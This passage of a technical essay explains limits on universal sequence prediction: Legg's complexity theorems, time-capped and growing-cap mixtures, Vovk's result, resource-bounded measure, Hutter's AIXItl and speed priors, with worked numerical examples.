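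1. Run all programs of n bits or less in parallel until h of them have printed k + 1 symbols.
2. Among those h, take the first in a fixed order whose first k symbols match the data.
3. Guess that program's next symbol. If no program matches, guess 0.

The wait in step 1 always ends, because h programs print for ever. Only finitely many programs stall, so their outputs have a maximum length. Once the data are longer than that, the h programs that finish are exactly the ones that never stall. They include the program that generated the data, and the data eliminate the wrong programs ahead of it one by one.

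Three toy programs illustrate the role of h, the number of programs that print for ever. Program A quickly prints 000000…, program B slowly prints 010101…, and program C quickly prints 011 and then hangs. Only A and B print for ever, so h = 2. Suppose the data come from B.

| Symbol to guess | Data so far | First two programs to get that far | Guess | Actual symbol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | none | A (0) and C (0) | 0, from A | 0 |
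| 2nd | 0 | A (00) and C (01) | 0, from A | 1 |
| 3rd | 01 | A (000) and C (011) | 1, from C | 0 |
| 4th | 010 | A (0000) and B (0101) | 1, from B | 1 |
| 5th | 0101 | A (00000) and B (01010) | 0, from B | 0 |

C never prints a fourth symbol, so from the fourth symbol on the predictor has to wait for B and makes no more mistakes.

The method fails if h is wrong. With h = 3, the predictor waits forever for C's fourth symbol. With h = 1, it uses only A, which always finishes first. A stops matching the data at the second symbol, so the predictor falls back on guessing 0 and is wrong on every other symbol forever.

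Since h is less than 2ⁿ⁺¹, it fits in n + 1 bits, and about 2 log₂(n + 1) more bits mark where the number ends. At level n = 1,000, the total is about 1,021 bits, plus a fixed amount of code for the three steps.

### What the extra bits contain

The number h is compressed information about halting. There are 2,097,151 programs of 20 bits or fewer, so a list of which ones stall would need about two million bits, one for each program. The count h takes only 21 bits, and in the long run it is as useful as the list.

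The same trick works for the ordinary halting problem. If we knew that exactly 700,000 of these programs eventually halt, we could run them all until 700,000 had halted and conclude that the rest never will. A commenter on the essay *Glass box learners want to be black box* describes a version that uses Chaitin's constant, the probability that a program whose bits are chosen by coin tosses halts. The stored digits determine how long to wait, and each extra digit halves, on average, the share of programs that would eventually halt but are cut off at the deadline.

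No short program can print h. If one could, replacing the stored number with that program would give a short predictor that covers level n, which Theorem 4.3 rules out. So h is almost incompressible, with a complexity of at least n minus a term of order log n. Any computer can easily store 1,021 bits, but it is hard to find out which 1,021 bits to store.

### A sequence that defeats every short predictor

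Theorem 4.3 concerns the class as a whole and leaves open whether each sequence in it has a short predictor of its own. To settle this, Legg defines a second measure of a sequence's complexity, the length of the shortest predictor that learns it. This is never much more than K, because a predictor can run the program that prints the sequence, but it can be far less. It is tiny for the million coin tosses, whether they are followed by 0s or repeated forever.

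Legg's Theorem 6.1 shows that the simplest predictor that learns a sequence can be nearly as complex as the sequence. For every n, there is a sequence that no predictor shorter than n bits learns, although the sequence's Kolmogorov complexity is only n plus a term of order log n.

The proof builds a predictor that copies guesses from other predictors. It contains a count of the programs shorter than n bits that are genuine predictors, meaning that they give an answer for every string. It uses this count much as the earlier predictor used h, to identify the genuine predictors after finitely many steps. For each prediction, it copies the guess of the one with the fewest mistakes so far.

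The hard sequence is the manager's diagonal sequence, in which each symbol differs from the prediction of the short predictor that has made the fewest mistakes so far. With three short predictors, each symbol adds a mistake to one that has the fewest, so after 300 symbols all three have made at least 100 mistakes. Their mistakes keep increasing without limit, so none of the three learns the sequence. The manager's code takes n bits plus a logarithmic term, because the count is its only long part, and the complexity of the diagonal sequence exceeds that length by at most a constant.

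Legg infers that a predictor cannot learn the missing information by watching the sequence. A predictor that is too short still fails on the sequence, however many symbols it has seen. The coin tosses contain far more information, but a predictor can either copy it from the data or do without it.

### Only very slow sequences require the extra bits

Legg's Lemma 6.2 describes a single short predictor that learns every sequence a program can print reasonably fast. After seeing n symbols, it runs every program of up to n bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps each. It keeps the programs that have printed at least n + 1 symbols and match the data, takes the first of them in a fixed order, and guesses that program's next symbol. If none remain, it guesses 1.

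Suppose some program prints the sequence and, from some point on, always prints the nth symbol within its first 2ⁿ steps. Once n is also larger than the program's length, the predictor always keeps it. Each program ahead of it in the order can cause at most one wrong guess, because its output then contradicts the data. Only finitely many programs are ahead of it, so the predictor makes finitely many mistakes.

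The predictor needs no h because, like a mixture under a time cap, it never waits for a stalled program. The complexity of the sequence does not matter either, because the predictor starts considering a billion-bit program after a billion symbols, and the predictor's own length stays the same.

Legg notes that a faster-growing computable limit, such as 2 to the power 2ⁿ, would work as well as 2ⁿ. The predictor must then contain a description of the limit, which adds only a few bits for limits like these. So if no predictor shorter than 1,000 bits can learn a sequence, every program that prints the sequence must exceed, infinitely often, any time limit that a program much shorter than 1,000 bits can calculate.

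The short predictor misses some very simple sequences. The K of its own diagonal sequence is a small constant, but the obvious program for that sequence takes roughly 4ⁿ steps to reach the nth symbol. So this predictor learns fast sequences of any complexity, but the highest complexity up to which it learns every sequence is a small constant.

Legg discusses whether different assumptions would give a more encouraging theory. Giving the predictors an oracle would make them even less realistic. Limiting the predictors' resources only rules out some of them, so the same bounds apply. In his view, limiting the time allowed to print the sequence makes the problem trivial, because the short predictor then always succeeds. Limiting the memory does the same, since it also limits the time. He suggests that a useful theory would have to restrict both the sequences and the predictors, and measure how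 quickly the predictors learn.

The word "trivial" is fair for learning in the limit, which requires only that the number of mistakes be finite. But the short predictor takes about 4ⁿ⁺¹ steps per guess, which is about 5 × 10³⁰ after 50 symbols.

### What no proof can establish

Legg's Theorem 7.1 limits what we can prove about powerful predictors. If a formal system, such as the usual axioms of set theory, is consistent and can express statements of the form "program p covers level n", then there is a level above which it proves none of these statements, even though infinitely many of them are true at every level.

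The proof follows Chaitin's proof of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. It uses a program that goes through all possible proofs in the system until it finds a proof that some p covers level n, then prints p and stops. The program has to contain the axioms, a proof checker and the number n. If the axioms and the checker take 5,000 bits and n is a million, the whole program is shorter than 5,100 bits, because writing down n takes about 30 bits. If the search succeeded, it would print a predictor that covers level one million and has a complexity of roughly 5,100 bits at most. By Theorem 4.3, such a predictor needs close to a million bits. The search therefore never succeeds, so no such proof exists.

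The 2006 paper reverses the inequality for the complexity of p at this step. The later report by Legg, Poland and Zeugmann (2008), *On the Limits of Learning with Computational Models*, gives it correctly. Both versions also assume that whatever the system proves is true, which is a stronger condition than consistency. Consistency is enough if the system can also prove Theorem 4.3, because it would then prove both that p has a high complexity and that a short program prints p, which would make it inconsistent.

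The result is consistent with Lemma 4.2, which proves that a predictor exists for every level. At level 2,000, for example, we could write out Legg's predictor once for each possible value of h, and we can prove that at least one of these programs covers the level. If the threshold is below 2,000, we cannot prove within the system which one does.

Legg puts the threshold "in the order of 1000" for reasonable choices of formal system and machine, and Legg and colleagues repeat the figure in 2008. Neither paper derives it or counts the bits that the axioms and the proof checker take up on the chosen machine, which mainly determine the threshold. A thousand bits is 125 characters of plain text. The threshold could plausibly be that low or lower on a machine with a built-in proof checker, but it could well be much higher on an ordinary machine.

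The theorem rules out a proof that a given program learns every sequence up to a high level of complexity, including sequences that are extremely slow to compute. It does not rule out proofs about other large classes of sequences, such as the proof of Lemma 6.2. Legg concludes that mathematics cannot find very powerful predictors and that developing them must at some point become mainly experimental, which goes further than the theorem. Experiments cannot replace the missing proofs, since no finite number of tests can confirm that a predictor will eventually stop making mistakes.

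A predictor with high complexity is not always hard to understand. Legg's predictor for level n is a few lines of code and one number. We understand every line, but we cannot check the number.

### Length, errors and running time

Legg writes that "only very complex algorithms can be truly powerful predictors." This accurately summarizes his theorems if both words are read more narrowly than usual, with "powerful" meaning able to learn to predict every computable sequence up to a high complexity, and "complex" meaning that the algorithm's shortest program is long.

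A complex predictor need not be general. For example, a predictor could store a randomly chosen guess for every binary string of up to 19 symbols and guess 0 on all longer strings. Its complexity would be about a million bits, one for each stored guess, but it would learn only the sequences that are all 0s from some point on.

A predictor that covers a high level may still learn slowly. If the toy program C instead printed 0111… for a million symbols before hanging, the predictor with h = 2 would use A and C for all of that time. Neither matches the data after the third symbol, so the predictor would guess 0 and be wrong about half a million times before it first used B. A short program can print far more than a million symbols before it hangs, and no computable function of its length limits how many. Legg's predictor can therefore make an extremely large, though finite, number of mistakes.

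A longer predictor can avoid this by storing which programs of 20 bits or less never stall and predicting each symbol by a majority vote of those that still match the data. Every wrong guess eliminates at least half of the remaining programs, so there are at most 20 mistakes. This predictor is about two million bits long, whereas Legg's version needs only a few dozen bits on top of its fixed code.

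If a program can list all the sequences in a class, a predictor for that class can be short and still make few mistakes. The simple rule from the last section, which follows the first listed sequence that fits the data, can make up to 499 mistakes on the 500th sequence. Guessing with a weighted mixture of the listed sequences, a method that Freivalds, Barzdins and Podnieks survey in *Inductive Inference of Recursive Functions*, leads to about log₂ n mistakes on the nth sequence, plus smaller terms. For the 500th sequence, the main term is about 9.

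Making fewer mistakes can take an enormous amount of time, however. Podnieks (1977), in *Computational complexity of prediction strategies*, proved that for strategies with at most log₂ n mistakes, the number of steps needed for the mth guess grows like 2 to the power 2ᶜᵐ, where c is a constant. Freivalds and colleagues describe the trade-off in more detail for a method that has to work with any list of sequences and can learn about the list only by looking up single symbols in it. If it may look up 2ᵐ symbols for the mth guess, on some list it makes at least about 2 log₂ n mistakes for infinitely many n. If it may look up 2 to the power 2ᵐ symbols, the bound falls to about log₂ n + log₂ log₂ n. For n equal to a million, the two formulas give about 40 and 24 mistakes, up to a constant. Legg's theorems do not reflect this difference because they count neither mistakes nor steps.

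### Can a learner get the complexity from its data?

A short learning program cannot escape Legg's bound by growing more complex as it reads its data, because under his definitions whatever a predictor works out from the history is part of the rule. A 500-bit program that has read a billion symbols and filled its memory with what it found is still a 500-bit predictor under the theorem. Its diagonal sequence is as simple as before, and the program gets every symbol of that sequence wrong, however much it has read.

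Legg and colleagues state that their predictors have no information apart from the history of the sequence. If a short program could also read training data before the sequence begins, the predictor would consist of the program and the data together, and their joint complexity could be much higher than the program's own. The program could then cover level 1,000 if the data contained the right value of h for that level, but the same number of random bits would almost certainly give it the wrong value.

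So training can supply the complexity only if the training data already contain the relevant information. Ebtekar and colleagues prove a related result about a universal mixture with access to all the information a learner starts with, including its past data. Another predictor can do much better than this mixture on a sequence only to the extent that its program contains further information about that sequence. They also prove that no short program can create such information, even with random numbers. Their theorem concerns loss on one sequence, whereas Legg's concerns a whole class, but both imply that a learner has to get the missing information from somewhere.

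The essay *Glass box learners want to be black box* applies Legg's theorem to language models. The algorithm that trains such a model is fairly simple, but the trained model that makes the predictions is highly complicated. The essay considers this consistent with the theorem, because a simple program can be the starting point for a powerful predictor, but the predictor itself will be complex.

The comparison is partly reasonable, because the training text is the kind of outside information that Legg's definitions leave out. But the theorem does not explain why the trained model is complicated. It requires complexity only of predictors that cover a high level, and there is no reason to think that any language model does. Covering level n takes close to n bits of information about which programs stall, and ordinary text is unlikely to contain them. Text is a good source of facts about the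 world and about how people write. A predictor may well need many of these facts to forecast text after seeing only a little of it, but Legg's theorems give no lower bound on how many.

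## What does a mixture of time-limited hypotheses cover?

Capping the running time of the hypotheses makes their mixture computable and preserves the regret bound for every hypothesis within the cap. But for any cap, some sequences require hypotheses that run slightly longer.

### Building the capped mixture

The construction limits each program to l bits and gives it at most T(n) steps to print its first n symbols.

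1. Run every program of at most l bits for T(n) steps.
2. Drop, for good, every program that has printed fewer than n symbols or whose output contradicts the data.
3. Give each surviving program of length L the weight 2⁻ᴸ.
4. Give a 1 the share of the surviving weight that belongs to programs whose nth symbol is 1. If no program survives, give it 1/2.

For example, suppose three programs remain, one of 10 bits that prints a 1 next and two of 12 bits that print a 0. Their weights are in the ratio 4 : 1 : 1, so the probability of a 1 is 2/3.

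With l = 20, the programs of each length from 0 to 20 start with a total weight of 1, so all the weights add up to 21. If a 20-bit program prints the data and meets every deadline, the mixture loses at most 20 + log₂ 21 ≈ 24.4 bits, so it makes at most 24 wrong guesses.

If T(n) is a million steps, running all 2,097,151 programs of up to 20 bits takes about 2 × 10¹² steps per prediction, which is 35 minutes on a machine that does a billion steps per second. With a length limit of l = 40 bits, it takes about 2 × 10¹⁸ steps, or 70 years. Each extra bit of length doubles the time.

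The programs can also compute probabilities instead of printing a single sequence. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, which sets out Marcus Hutter's theory of general agents, defines the mixture in this form. A program may compute numbers that are not consistent probabilities, and correcting them requires running it on about 2k strings when the data are k binary symbols. With a time cap of t steps, the computation then takes on the order of 2k · 2ˡ · t steps. The thousandth symbol takes about 2 × 10¹⁵ steps when l = 20 and t = 1,000,000.

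### Which hypotheses the caps admit

The regret bound holds for every sequence that some program prints within both caps, and it fails for every other sequence. The pool is finite, so if no admitted program prints a sequence, all of them will have mispredicted it after finitely many symbols. From then on, the mixture gives every symbol a probability of 1/2 and loses one bit per symbol, while a program outside the pool that prints the sequence loses nothing. In the version with probabilities, the mixture dominates every admitted measure and, trivially, some others, such as averages of admitted ones.

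A capped mixture covers a sequence if at least one of the sequence's programs meets the caps. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* points out that some tasks, such as computing the digits of π, have both short, slow programs and long, fast ones. Suppose that the shortest program for a sequence has 100 bits but misses its deadlines, and the shortest one that meets them has 300 bits. The universal mixture M loses at most about 100 bits on this sequence. A capped mixture with l = 300 loses at most about 300, and one with l = 200 never learns the sequence.

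According to the same work, classification and many sequence prediction problems often fit under reasonable caps, because the probabilities are easy to calculate once the rule is known. Playing against a strong opponent may not fit, since the agent must also predict the opponent. The chemistry of biomolecules may not fit either.

### Letting the length cap grow

A fixed length cap excludes some very simple sequences. One example is the diagonal sequence of the mixture with l = 20. The mixture gives each symbol of that sequence a probability of at most 1/2, so each symbol eliminates at least half of the surviving weight. The weight starts at 21, and no single program weighs less than 2⁻²⁰, so no program is left after 25 symbols. From then on the mixture gives both symbols equal probability and loses one bit per symbol forever, although the sequence is just 25 particular symbols followed by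 endless 1s. Allowing each program more time would not remove the problem, because the mixture with the larger time cap has a diagonal sequence of the same kind.

The remedy is to let l grow with the data. If l is log₂ n, rounded down, the mixture runs at most about 2n programs at symbol n, so when T(n) is a polynomial such as n², the computing time for each prediction is polynomial too. A program of L bits enters at symbol 2ᴸ and only has to meet the time cap from then on. The mixture therefore eventually includes every program that keeps within the time cap from some point on, whatever its length.

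But a 30-bit program enters only at symbol 1,073,741,824. Until then, the mixture's predictions depend on shorter programs. If none of them captures any of the pattern, the mixture does no better than a fair coin, so it loses about a billion bits and makes about half a billion wrong guesses. On a sequence designed to make its guesses wrong, it could be wrong a billion times. If the program had been in the mixture from the start, the mixture would have lost only a few dozen bits.

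This becomes a proper mixture if each program assigns probability 1/2 to each bit until it enters. The regret against a program of L bits is then at most about 2ᴸ + log₂(1/w) bits, where w is the program's weight. This bound does not depend on the length of the data, so the mixture still learns the sequence in the limit, but the bound has grown from roughly L to roughly 2ᴸ.

A faster schedule shortens the wait and raises the cost.

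| Length cap at symbol n | Symbol at which a 30-bit program enters | Programs to run at symbol 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| log₂ n | 1,073,741,824 | 2,047 |
| 2 log₂ n | 32,768 | 2,097,151 |
| 3 log₂ n | 1,024 | 2,147,483,647 |
| n | 30 | about 4 × 10³⁰⁸ |

Legg's slow simple predictor uses the schedule in the last row. Any fixed multiple of log₂ n keeps the number of programs polynomial in n, but long programs still enter very late. Under the first schedule, the fast 300-bit program from the earlier example enters at about symbol 2 × 10⁹⁰.

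### Every time cap has a sequence just above it

When the length cap grows, the only permanent limit is the time cap. With T(n) = n² and a length cap of log₂ n, predicting symbol n takes about 2n · n² = 2n³ steps. The diagonal program makes every prediction up to the nth, which takes about n⁴/2 steps plus some bookkeeping. This exceeds the n² cap, as it must, because otherwise the mixture would learn a sequence on which it is always wrong.

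A mixture with the cap n⁵ contains the diagonal program and learns its sequence. The new mixture's own diagonal sequence takes about 2n⁷/7 steps, again over the cap. A mixture with the cap n⁸ includes that sequence but misses another. The same happens at every polynomial cap, so no polynomial-time predictor learns every sequence that some program prints in polynomial time.

The time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965, establishes a similar hierarchy for computation. With somewhat more time, a computer can solve problems that no program solves within the original limit. In the modern form of the theorem, for a limit of T(n) steps, "somewhat more" means anything that grows faster than T(n) · log T(n). The proof also uses a program that runs other programs up to the time limit and does the opposite of what they do.

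The hierarchy theorem applies to predictors because learning a sequence gives a way to compute it. Suppose a predictor takes P(n) steps for its nth guess and makes its last mistake on a sequence at symbol 500. A program can then print the whole sequence by storing the first 500 symbols and running the predictor on what it has printed so far to get each later symbol. It reaches symbol n in about n · P(n) steps. The predictor therefore cannot learn any sequence that takes essentially longer than this to compute, and by the theorem such sequences always exist. The diagonal construction gives a specific sequence on which every guess is wrong.

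If the length limit l grows more slowly with n, the mixture's running time stays closer to the time cap on its programs. With l = log₂ log₂ n, the mixture runs only about 2 log₂ n programs for each guess, so its running time is within a logarithmic factor of the cap. But a 30-bit program then enters the mixture only when n has more than 300 million digits.

Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016) observe in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* that M, like each prior with a time penalty, succeeds on some class of sequences and therefore lies outside that class.

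### Vovk's theorem on simple random sources

The capped mixtures above are easiest to analyse when a program generates the data without randomness. Vovk (1989), in *Prediction of Stochastic Sequences*, studied how to estimate the probability of the next symbol when a sufficiently simple random mechanism generates the data. His theorem, as Filan and colleagues state it, uses two limits fixed in advance, α(n) and γ(n). A measure is simple if a universal machine can calculate the probability of any string of length n from the first α(n) bits of some program, in at most γ(n) steps. The program may be infinitely long.

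For example, a coin's bias may change at symbols 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. At each of these points, one bit of the program sets the chance of a 1 to 1/4 or 3/4 until the next change. Calculating the probability of a string of length n uses only about log₂ n bits of the program. If the infinite list of biases came from coin tosses, no finite program would produce it, but the measure would still meet the definition.

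Vovk proved that if α grows like log n, γ is a polynomial, and both are computable in polynomial time, then a single measure computable in polynomial time predicts the sequences from all these sources. A limit of c log₂ n bits leaves only nᶜ possible program beginnings at symbol n, so a program can try them all in polynomial time. The growing length cap relies on the same count.

In the coin example, a predictor can mix the two possible biases equally at the start of each block and lose at most one bit more per block than a predictor that has the whole list of biases, or about 30 bits over the first billion symbols. However, its probability for a 1 returns to 1/2 at the start of every block, so its forecasts never converge to the true probabilities. Its extra loss grows with the logarithm of the data's length, whereas M's extra loss on a computable measure stays below a constant.

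Filan and colleagues object that Vovk's measure requires choosing α and γ at the start. For any choice, there are larger polynomials γ′ such that the measure fails on some sources that are simple under γ′. A prior that penalises running time instead of capping it avoids this choice.

### Betting strategies and the size of a class

Resource-bounded measure theory, a branch of complexity theory, has the same ladder with betting strategies in place of predictors. A gambler starts with some capital and bets on each symbol of a sequence at even odds, winning the amount staked on the symbol that occurs and losing the amount staked on the other. If d(w) is the capital after the string w, fair odds mean that

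d(w) = (d(w0) + d(w1)) / 2.

Mathematicians call such a function a martingale. A strategy succeeds on a sequence if its capital exceeds every bound at some time.

Every predictor that gives probabilities corresponds to such a strategy. If a gambler starts with a capital of 1 and divides it between the two symbols at each step in proportion to the predictor's probabilities, the capital after n symbols is 2ⁿ times the probability the predictor gives the string. Its base-2 logarithm is therefore the number of bits by which the predictor beats a fair coin. On twenty 1s in a row, Laplace's rule turns the capital into about 49,900, whose logarithm is the 15.6 bits of regret calculated earlier for the fair coin.

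Claus-Peter Schnorr used computable martingales to study randomness, as Lutz acknowledges in *Resource-Bounded Measure* (2011). Lutz's paper further develops a theory he introduced in 1992, in which a class of sequences has measure zero under a resource bound if a single betting strategy within the bound succeeds on every member. *Counting Martingales for Measure and Dimension in Complexity Classes* (2025) still uses this definition and adds that, under the classical bounds, strategies that may also throw money away give the same notion of measure. Such strategies correspond to semimeasures, so the distinction between measures and semimeasures, which matters for M, makes no difference here.

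The main case is strategies that run in polynomial time. Their natural counterpart is E, the class of yes-or-no problems solvable in time 2ᶜᵐ, where m is the length of the question and c is a constant. Listing all questions in order of length turns a problem into a sequence, with a 1 wherever the answer is yes. The nth question has about log₂ n bits, so, as *Feasible Depth* explains, the time limit is nᶜ steps for the nth symbol. So E is the class of sequences that some program prints in polynomial time.

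Each sequence in E has measure zero, because a strategy can compute each symbol and bet all its capital on it. The set of sequences under any one polynomial cap also has measure zero. The capped mixture loses only a bounded number of bits on each of them, so the capital of the corresponding strategy nearly doubles with every symbol in the long run. But E as a whole does not have measure zero, because for every polynomial-time strategy there is a sequence in E on which its capital stays bounded.

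This follows from Lutz's measure conservation theorem, whose proof is a version of the diagonal construction that allows for estimation errors. At each step, a program estimates the capital that would follow a 0 and the capital that would follow a 1, and prints the symbol with the lower estimate. With exact values, the capital could never rise, since the lower of two numbers is at most their average. Because the estimates introduce errors, the program halves the allowed error with every symbol. It can then keep the sum of the errors below 1/4, so capital that starts at 1/2 never passes 3/4.

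The theorem gives a stronger negative result about prediction than the diagonal sequence does. Suppose a polynomial-time predictor learns every sequence in some class, meaning that it makes only finitely many mistakes on each. A gambler can stake half of the current capital on each of its guesses, so a right guess multiplies the capital by 1.5 and a wrong one halves it. The capital then grows without limit on every sequence in the class. The class therefore has measure zero, so the sequences in E that a given polynomial-time predictor fails to learn have measure one within E.

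Lutz similarly pairs computable strategies with the class of all solvable problems, and strategies with no limit at all with the class of all sequences, where the theory reduces to ordinary measure theory. According to *Nondeterminisic Sublinear Time Has Measure 0 in P* (2018), extending the theory below exponential time seems harder, in particular for P, the class of problems that a computer can solve in time polynomial in the question's length. At the billionth symbol, the question has only about 30 bits, so a strategy whose running time is limited to a polynomial in 30 may not have time to read the billion earlier symbols.

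### AIXItl, an agent with both caps

Hutter's AIXI is an agent that plans with a universal mixture. It considers every computable environment, weights the simpler ones more heavily, and chooses the action with the highest expected total reward up to some horizon. AIXI is not computable, but *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* already contains a version with a time limit t and a length limit l.

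The direct approach is to replace the universal mixture with the time-limited one and plan as before, but planning multiplies the computation. With two possible actions, two possible observations and a horizon of 20 steps, the agent has to evaluate the mixture on 4²⁰ possible futures, or about 10¹². *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* argues that the resulting guarantee is useless in practice, because the rivals that this agent outperforms also plan by exhaustive search. For example, a chess program that searches exhaustively within a reasonable time plays very badly.

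AIXItl limits the agent's strategies rather than its hypotheses about the environment. It considers programs of at most l bits that use at most t steps per action. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of the total reward the program will collect from then on. AIXItl runs them all and takes the action with the highest estimate.

A useless program could output an enormous estimate of its reward, so AIXItl admits a program only with a proof that its estimates never exceed its expected reward under the universal mixture. This expected reward is not computable, but a program can approximate it from below, run the approximation for a fixed number of steps, and use the value reached as a provable lower bound. With enough time, such estimates come as close as one likes to the highest expected reward that any strategy can achieve. To find the admissible programs, AIXItl starts by checking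 every string up to a certain length to see whether it is a valid proof.

The optimality theorem compares AIXItl with any program that has at most l bits, uses at most t steps per action, and has a proof of validity within the length limit. After every possible history, the estimate behind AIXItl's action is at least as high as that program's. The theorem does not guarantee that AIXItl matches a program that acts well but cannot justify a high estimate in time, or one whose estimates are valid but have no short proof.

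The theorem also ranks estimates, and the agent may collect less reward than estimated. Suppose a program's estimate is 10 now and falls to 0 at the next step, although the program would still collect 9. A rival with an estimate of 1 then takes over, and the agent may end up with far less than 10. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* discusses the related difficulty that each program has to be able to continue a strategy that another began. In chess, it is hard to take over someone else's game halfway through but easy to replace the player between games.

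Each action takes on the order of t · 2ˡ steps, or about 10¹² for l = 20 and t = 1,000,000. The search for proofs takes far more steps. Checking all strings of 1,000 bits takes on the order of 1,000² · 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps, or about 10³⁰⁷, and a proof that a program is valid is usually much longer than the program.

Hutter would have preferred an agent that uses t steps per action and does at least as well as every other agent with the same limit. He notes that such an agent may not exist, just as no computable measure dominates all the others, and accepts the factor 2ˡ in running time instead. For problems that a known program solves, *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* removes this factor. Its algorithm searches for proofs that other programs always give the same answers as the known one within a stated time, and runs the program with the smallest time bound proved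 so far. Its fixed overhead is even larger than that of AIXItl's search for proofs.

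## Can slow hypotheses be penalised instead of excluded?

A mixture can keep every hypothesis, however slow, if it lowers a hypothesis's weight as its running time grows. For hypotheses that run in polynomial time, the penalty adds a loss that grows only logarithmically with the length of the data. However, on some data the penalised mixture takes exponential time or worse to compute.

### How small a share is enough?

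The earlier regret bounds rest on dominance, with its fixed fraction of the hypothesis's probability. Under a time penalty no fixed fraction works, since the hypothesis keeps running and its weight keeps falling. So let the fraction shrink with the length n of the string:

ξ(x) ≥ μ(x) / f(n)

Taking −log₂ of both sides gives

loss of ξ on x ≤ loss of μ on x + log₂ f(n)

| f(n) | Extra loss after 1,000,000 symbols | Extra loss per symbol |
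|---|---|---|
| 2²⁰, a constant | 20 bits | 0.00002 bits |
| n + 1 | about 20 bits | 0.00002 bits |
| n³ | about 60 bits | 0.00006 bits |
| 2 to the power √n | 1,000 bits | 0.001 bits |
| 2ⁿ | 1,000,000 bits | 1 bit |

The bound in the last row is useless, because even the fair coin, which learns nothing, satisfies it against every hypothesis. If f grows more slowly than every exponential, log₂ f(n) divided by n tends to zero, and so does the average extra loss per symbol.

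Laplace's rule is the standard example. *On Sequence Prediction for Arbitrary Measures* (Ryabko and Hutter, 2006) shows that it gives every string of n bits at least 1/(n + 1) of the probability that any coin of fixed bias gives it. The worst case is a coin that always lands on 1, which is why the rule lost 20 bits earlier on a million 1s.

They also prove two results for the weaker condition when μ generates the data at random. If f grows more slowly than every exponential, the expected gap between the two sets of probabilities, averaged over time, tends to zero. If f is a polynomial, the averaged gap itself tends to zero with probability 1. They leave open whether the second result holds for every f that grows more slowly than every exponential.

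A shrinking fraction doesn't guarantee good forecasts at every step. Suppose the data are all 1s, and a predictor gives each 1 probability 1, except at symbols 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, where it gives 1/2. It loses only 6 bits over a million symbols, but its forecasts at those places never improve. If the places are spaced further apart, f can grow as slowly as we like.

Mixing can cause the same problem. A mixture that includes a predictor with vanishing average loss also has vanishing average loss, which *Universal time-series forecasting with mixture predictors* (2020) treats as a main feature of this way of measuring error. But Ryabko and Hutter construct an example, again on endless 1s, in which the mixture is badly wrong at isolated steps. The first predictor gives the nth symbol probability n/(n + 1) of being a 1, so its forecasts converge. The second gives a 1 probability 1 except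 at symbols 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on, where it gives a 1 a small probability. If the two start with equal weights, the second has predicted so well by symbol 65,536 that it holds 99.8% of the weight. The mixture then gives a 1 a probability of about 0.6%, although the first predictor gives it more than 99.99%.

### Two priors that charge for time

Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the original speed prior, which *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* sets out in detail. He started from the fact that M gives high probability to some data that are extremely hard to compute. He wanted the total probability of everything that takes more than t steps to compute to be inversely proportional to t. He considered the usual alternative, a polynomial cap on running time, somewhat arbitrary.

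A machine that tosses coins can implement his prior:

1. Toss a coin until it lands heads. If this takes i tosses, the time budget is 2ⁱ steps.
2. Run a program whose bits come from further tosses.
3. Each time the program asks for another bit, halve the budget.
4. Stop when the budget runs out.

The prior probability of x is the chance that the output begins with x. Consider a program of L bits that prints x in t steps. The tosses produce its bits with probability 2⁻ᴸ. The budget halves L times, so it must start at about 2ᴸ · t or more, which has a probability of about 1/(2ᴸ · t). Multiplying the two shows that the prior charges for the program's length twice:

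S_Fast(x) ≈ sum of 2⁻²ᴸ / t over all programs that print x

The approximation holds up to a constant factor. Filan and colleagues introduced a variant that charges for length once:

S_Kt(x) = sum of 2⁻ᴸ / t over all programs that print x

The name comes from Levin's complexity Kt, which is the smallest sum of program length and the base-2 logarithm of running time over all programs for x. Under the newer prior, the strings that no program can print within t steps have a total probability of at most 1/t, so Schmidhuber's condition holds as an upper limit.

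Suppose a 100-bit program prints the first n symbols of a deterministic sequence in n² steps. A million symbols take 10¹² steps, and log₂ 10¹² is about 40, so the newer prior gives the string a probability of at least about 2⁻¹⁴⁰. A predictor using this prior therefore loses at most about 140 bits and makes at most about 140 wrong guesses, compared with 100 without the penalty. After a billion symbols the limit is about 160. With Schmidhuber's prior, the limit after a million symbols is about 240, because the program's 100 bits count twice.

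Neither prior requires the exponent 2 to be specified in advance. If a program takes n¹⁰ steps, the newer prior's limit on the loss rises to about 300 bits at a million symbols. Even for a running time of 2 to the power √n, which exceeds every polynomial, the limit is 1,100 bits at that length, and the average loss per symbol still tends to zero. The guarantee fails at 2ⁿ steps, where the penalty is one bit per symbol.

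### Why the errors may never stop

The bound on the loss grows without limit, whereas M's bound on the same sequence is constant. The following case suggests that this is a real weakness, not just a gap in the proof.

Suppose a sequence is 0 everywhere except at places 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. Suppose also that no fast program can distinguish the symbols at those places from coin tosses, but a short program can compute the first n symbols of the sequence in about n³ steps. A family of copying programs reads the symbols for those places from input and prints 0 everywhere else. After n symbols, the copying program that matches the data has read about log₂ n extra bits, which divides its weight by n. It has also run for about n steps, which divides its weight by n again.

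The copying program's weight therefore falls like 1/n², and the computing program's like 1/n³. The copying programs come to dominate the mixture and give the two possible symbols at each power of two equal probability, so the mixture loses about one bit at each of these positions forever, or about 19 bits over the first million symbols. Without the penalty, the computing program would come to dominate and the loss would stop.

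Under both priors, if some program prints data of length n in f(n) steps, programs that take much longer contribute a share of the probability that goes to zero as n grows. But if the faster program is 100 bits long and takes n² steps, the proof guarantees that programs taking n³ steps or more have a small share only when n is well above 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰).

### Random sources

For random data, Filan and colleagues consider measures that are estimable in polynomial time. This means that some program can calculate, in polynomial time and as an exact fraction, a number that stays within a constant factor of μ(x). Their Theorem 9 also requires these numbers to form a semimeasure. Let E be the expected number of errors, over n symbols, of a predictor that knows μ. The newer prior's expected number of errors is then at most

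E + 2D + 2√(E · D)

where D grows like log n, with a constant that depends on μ. If E is 100,000 and D is 25, the extra errors number at most about 3,200. If μ is deterministic, E is zero and only the logarithmic term remains.

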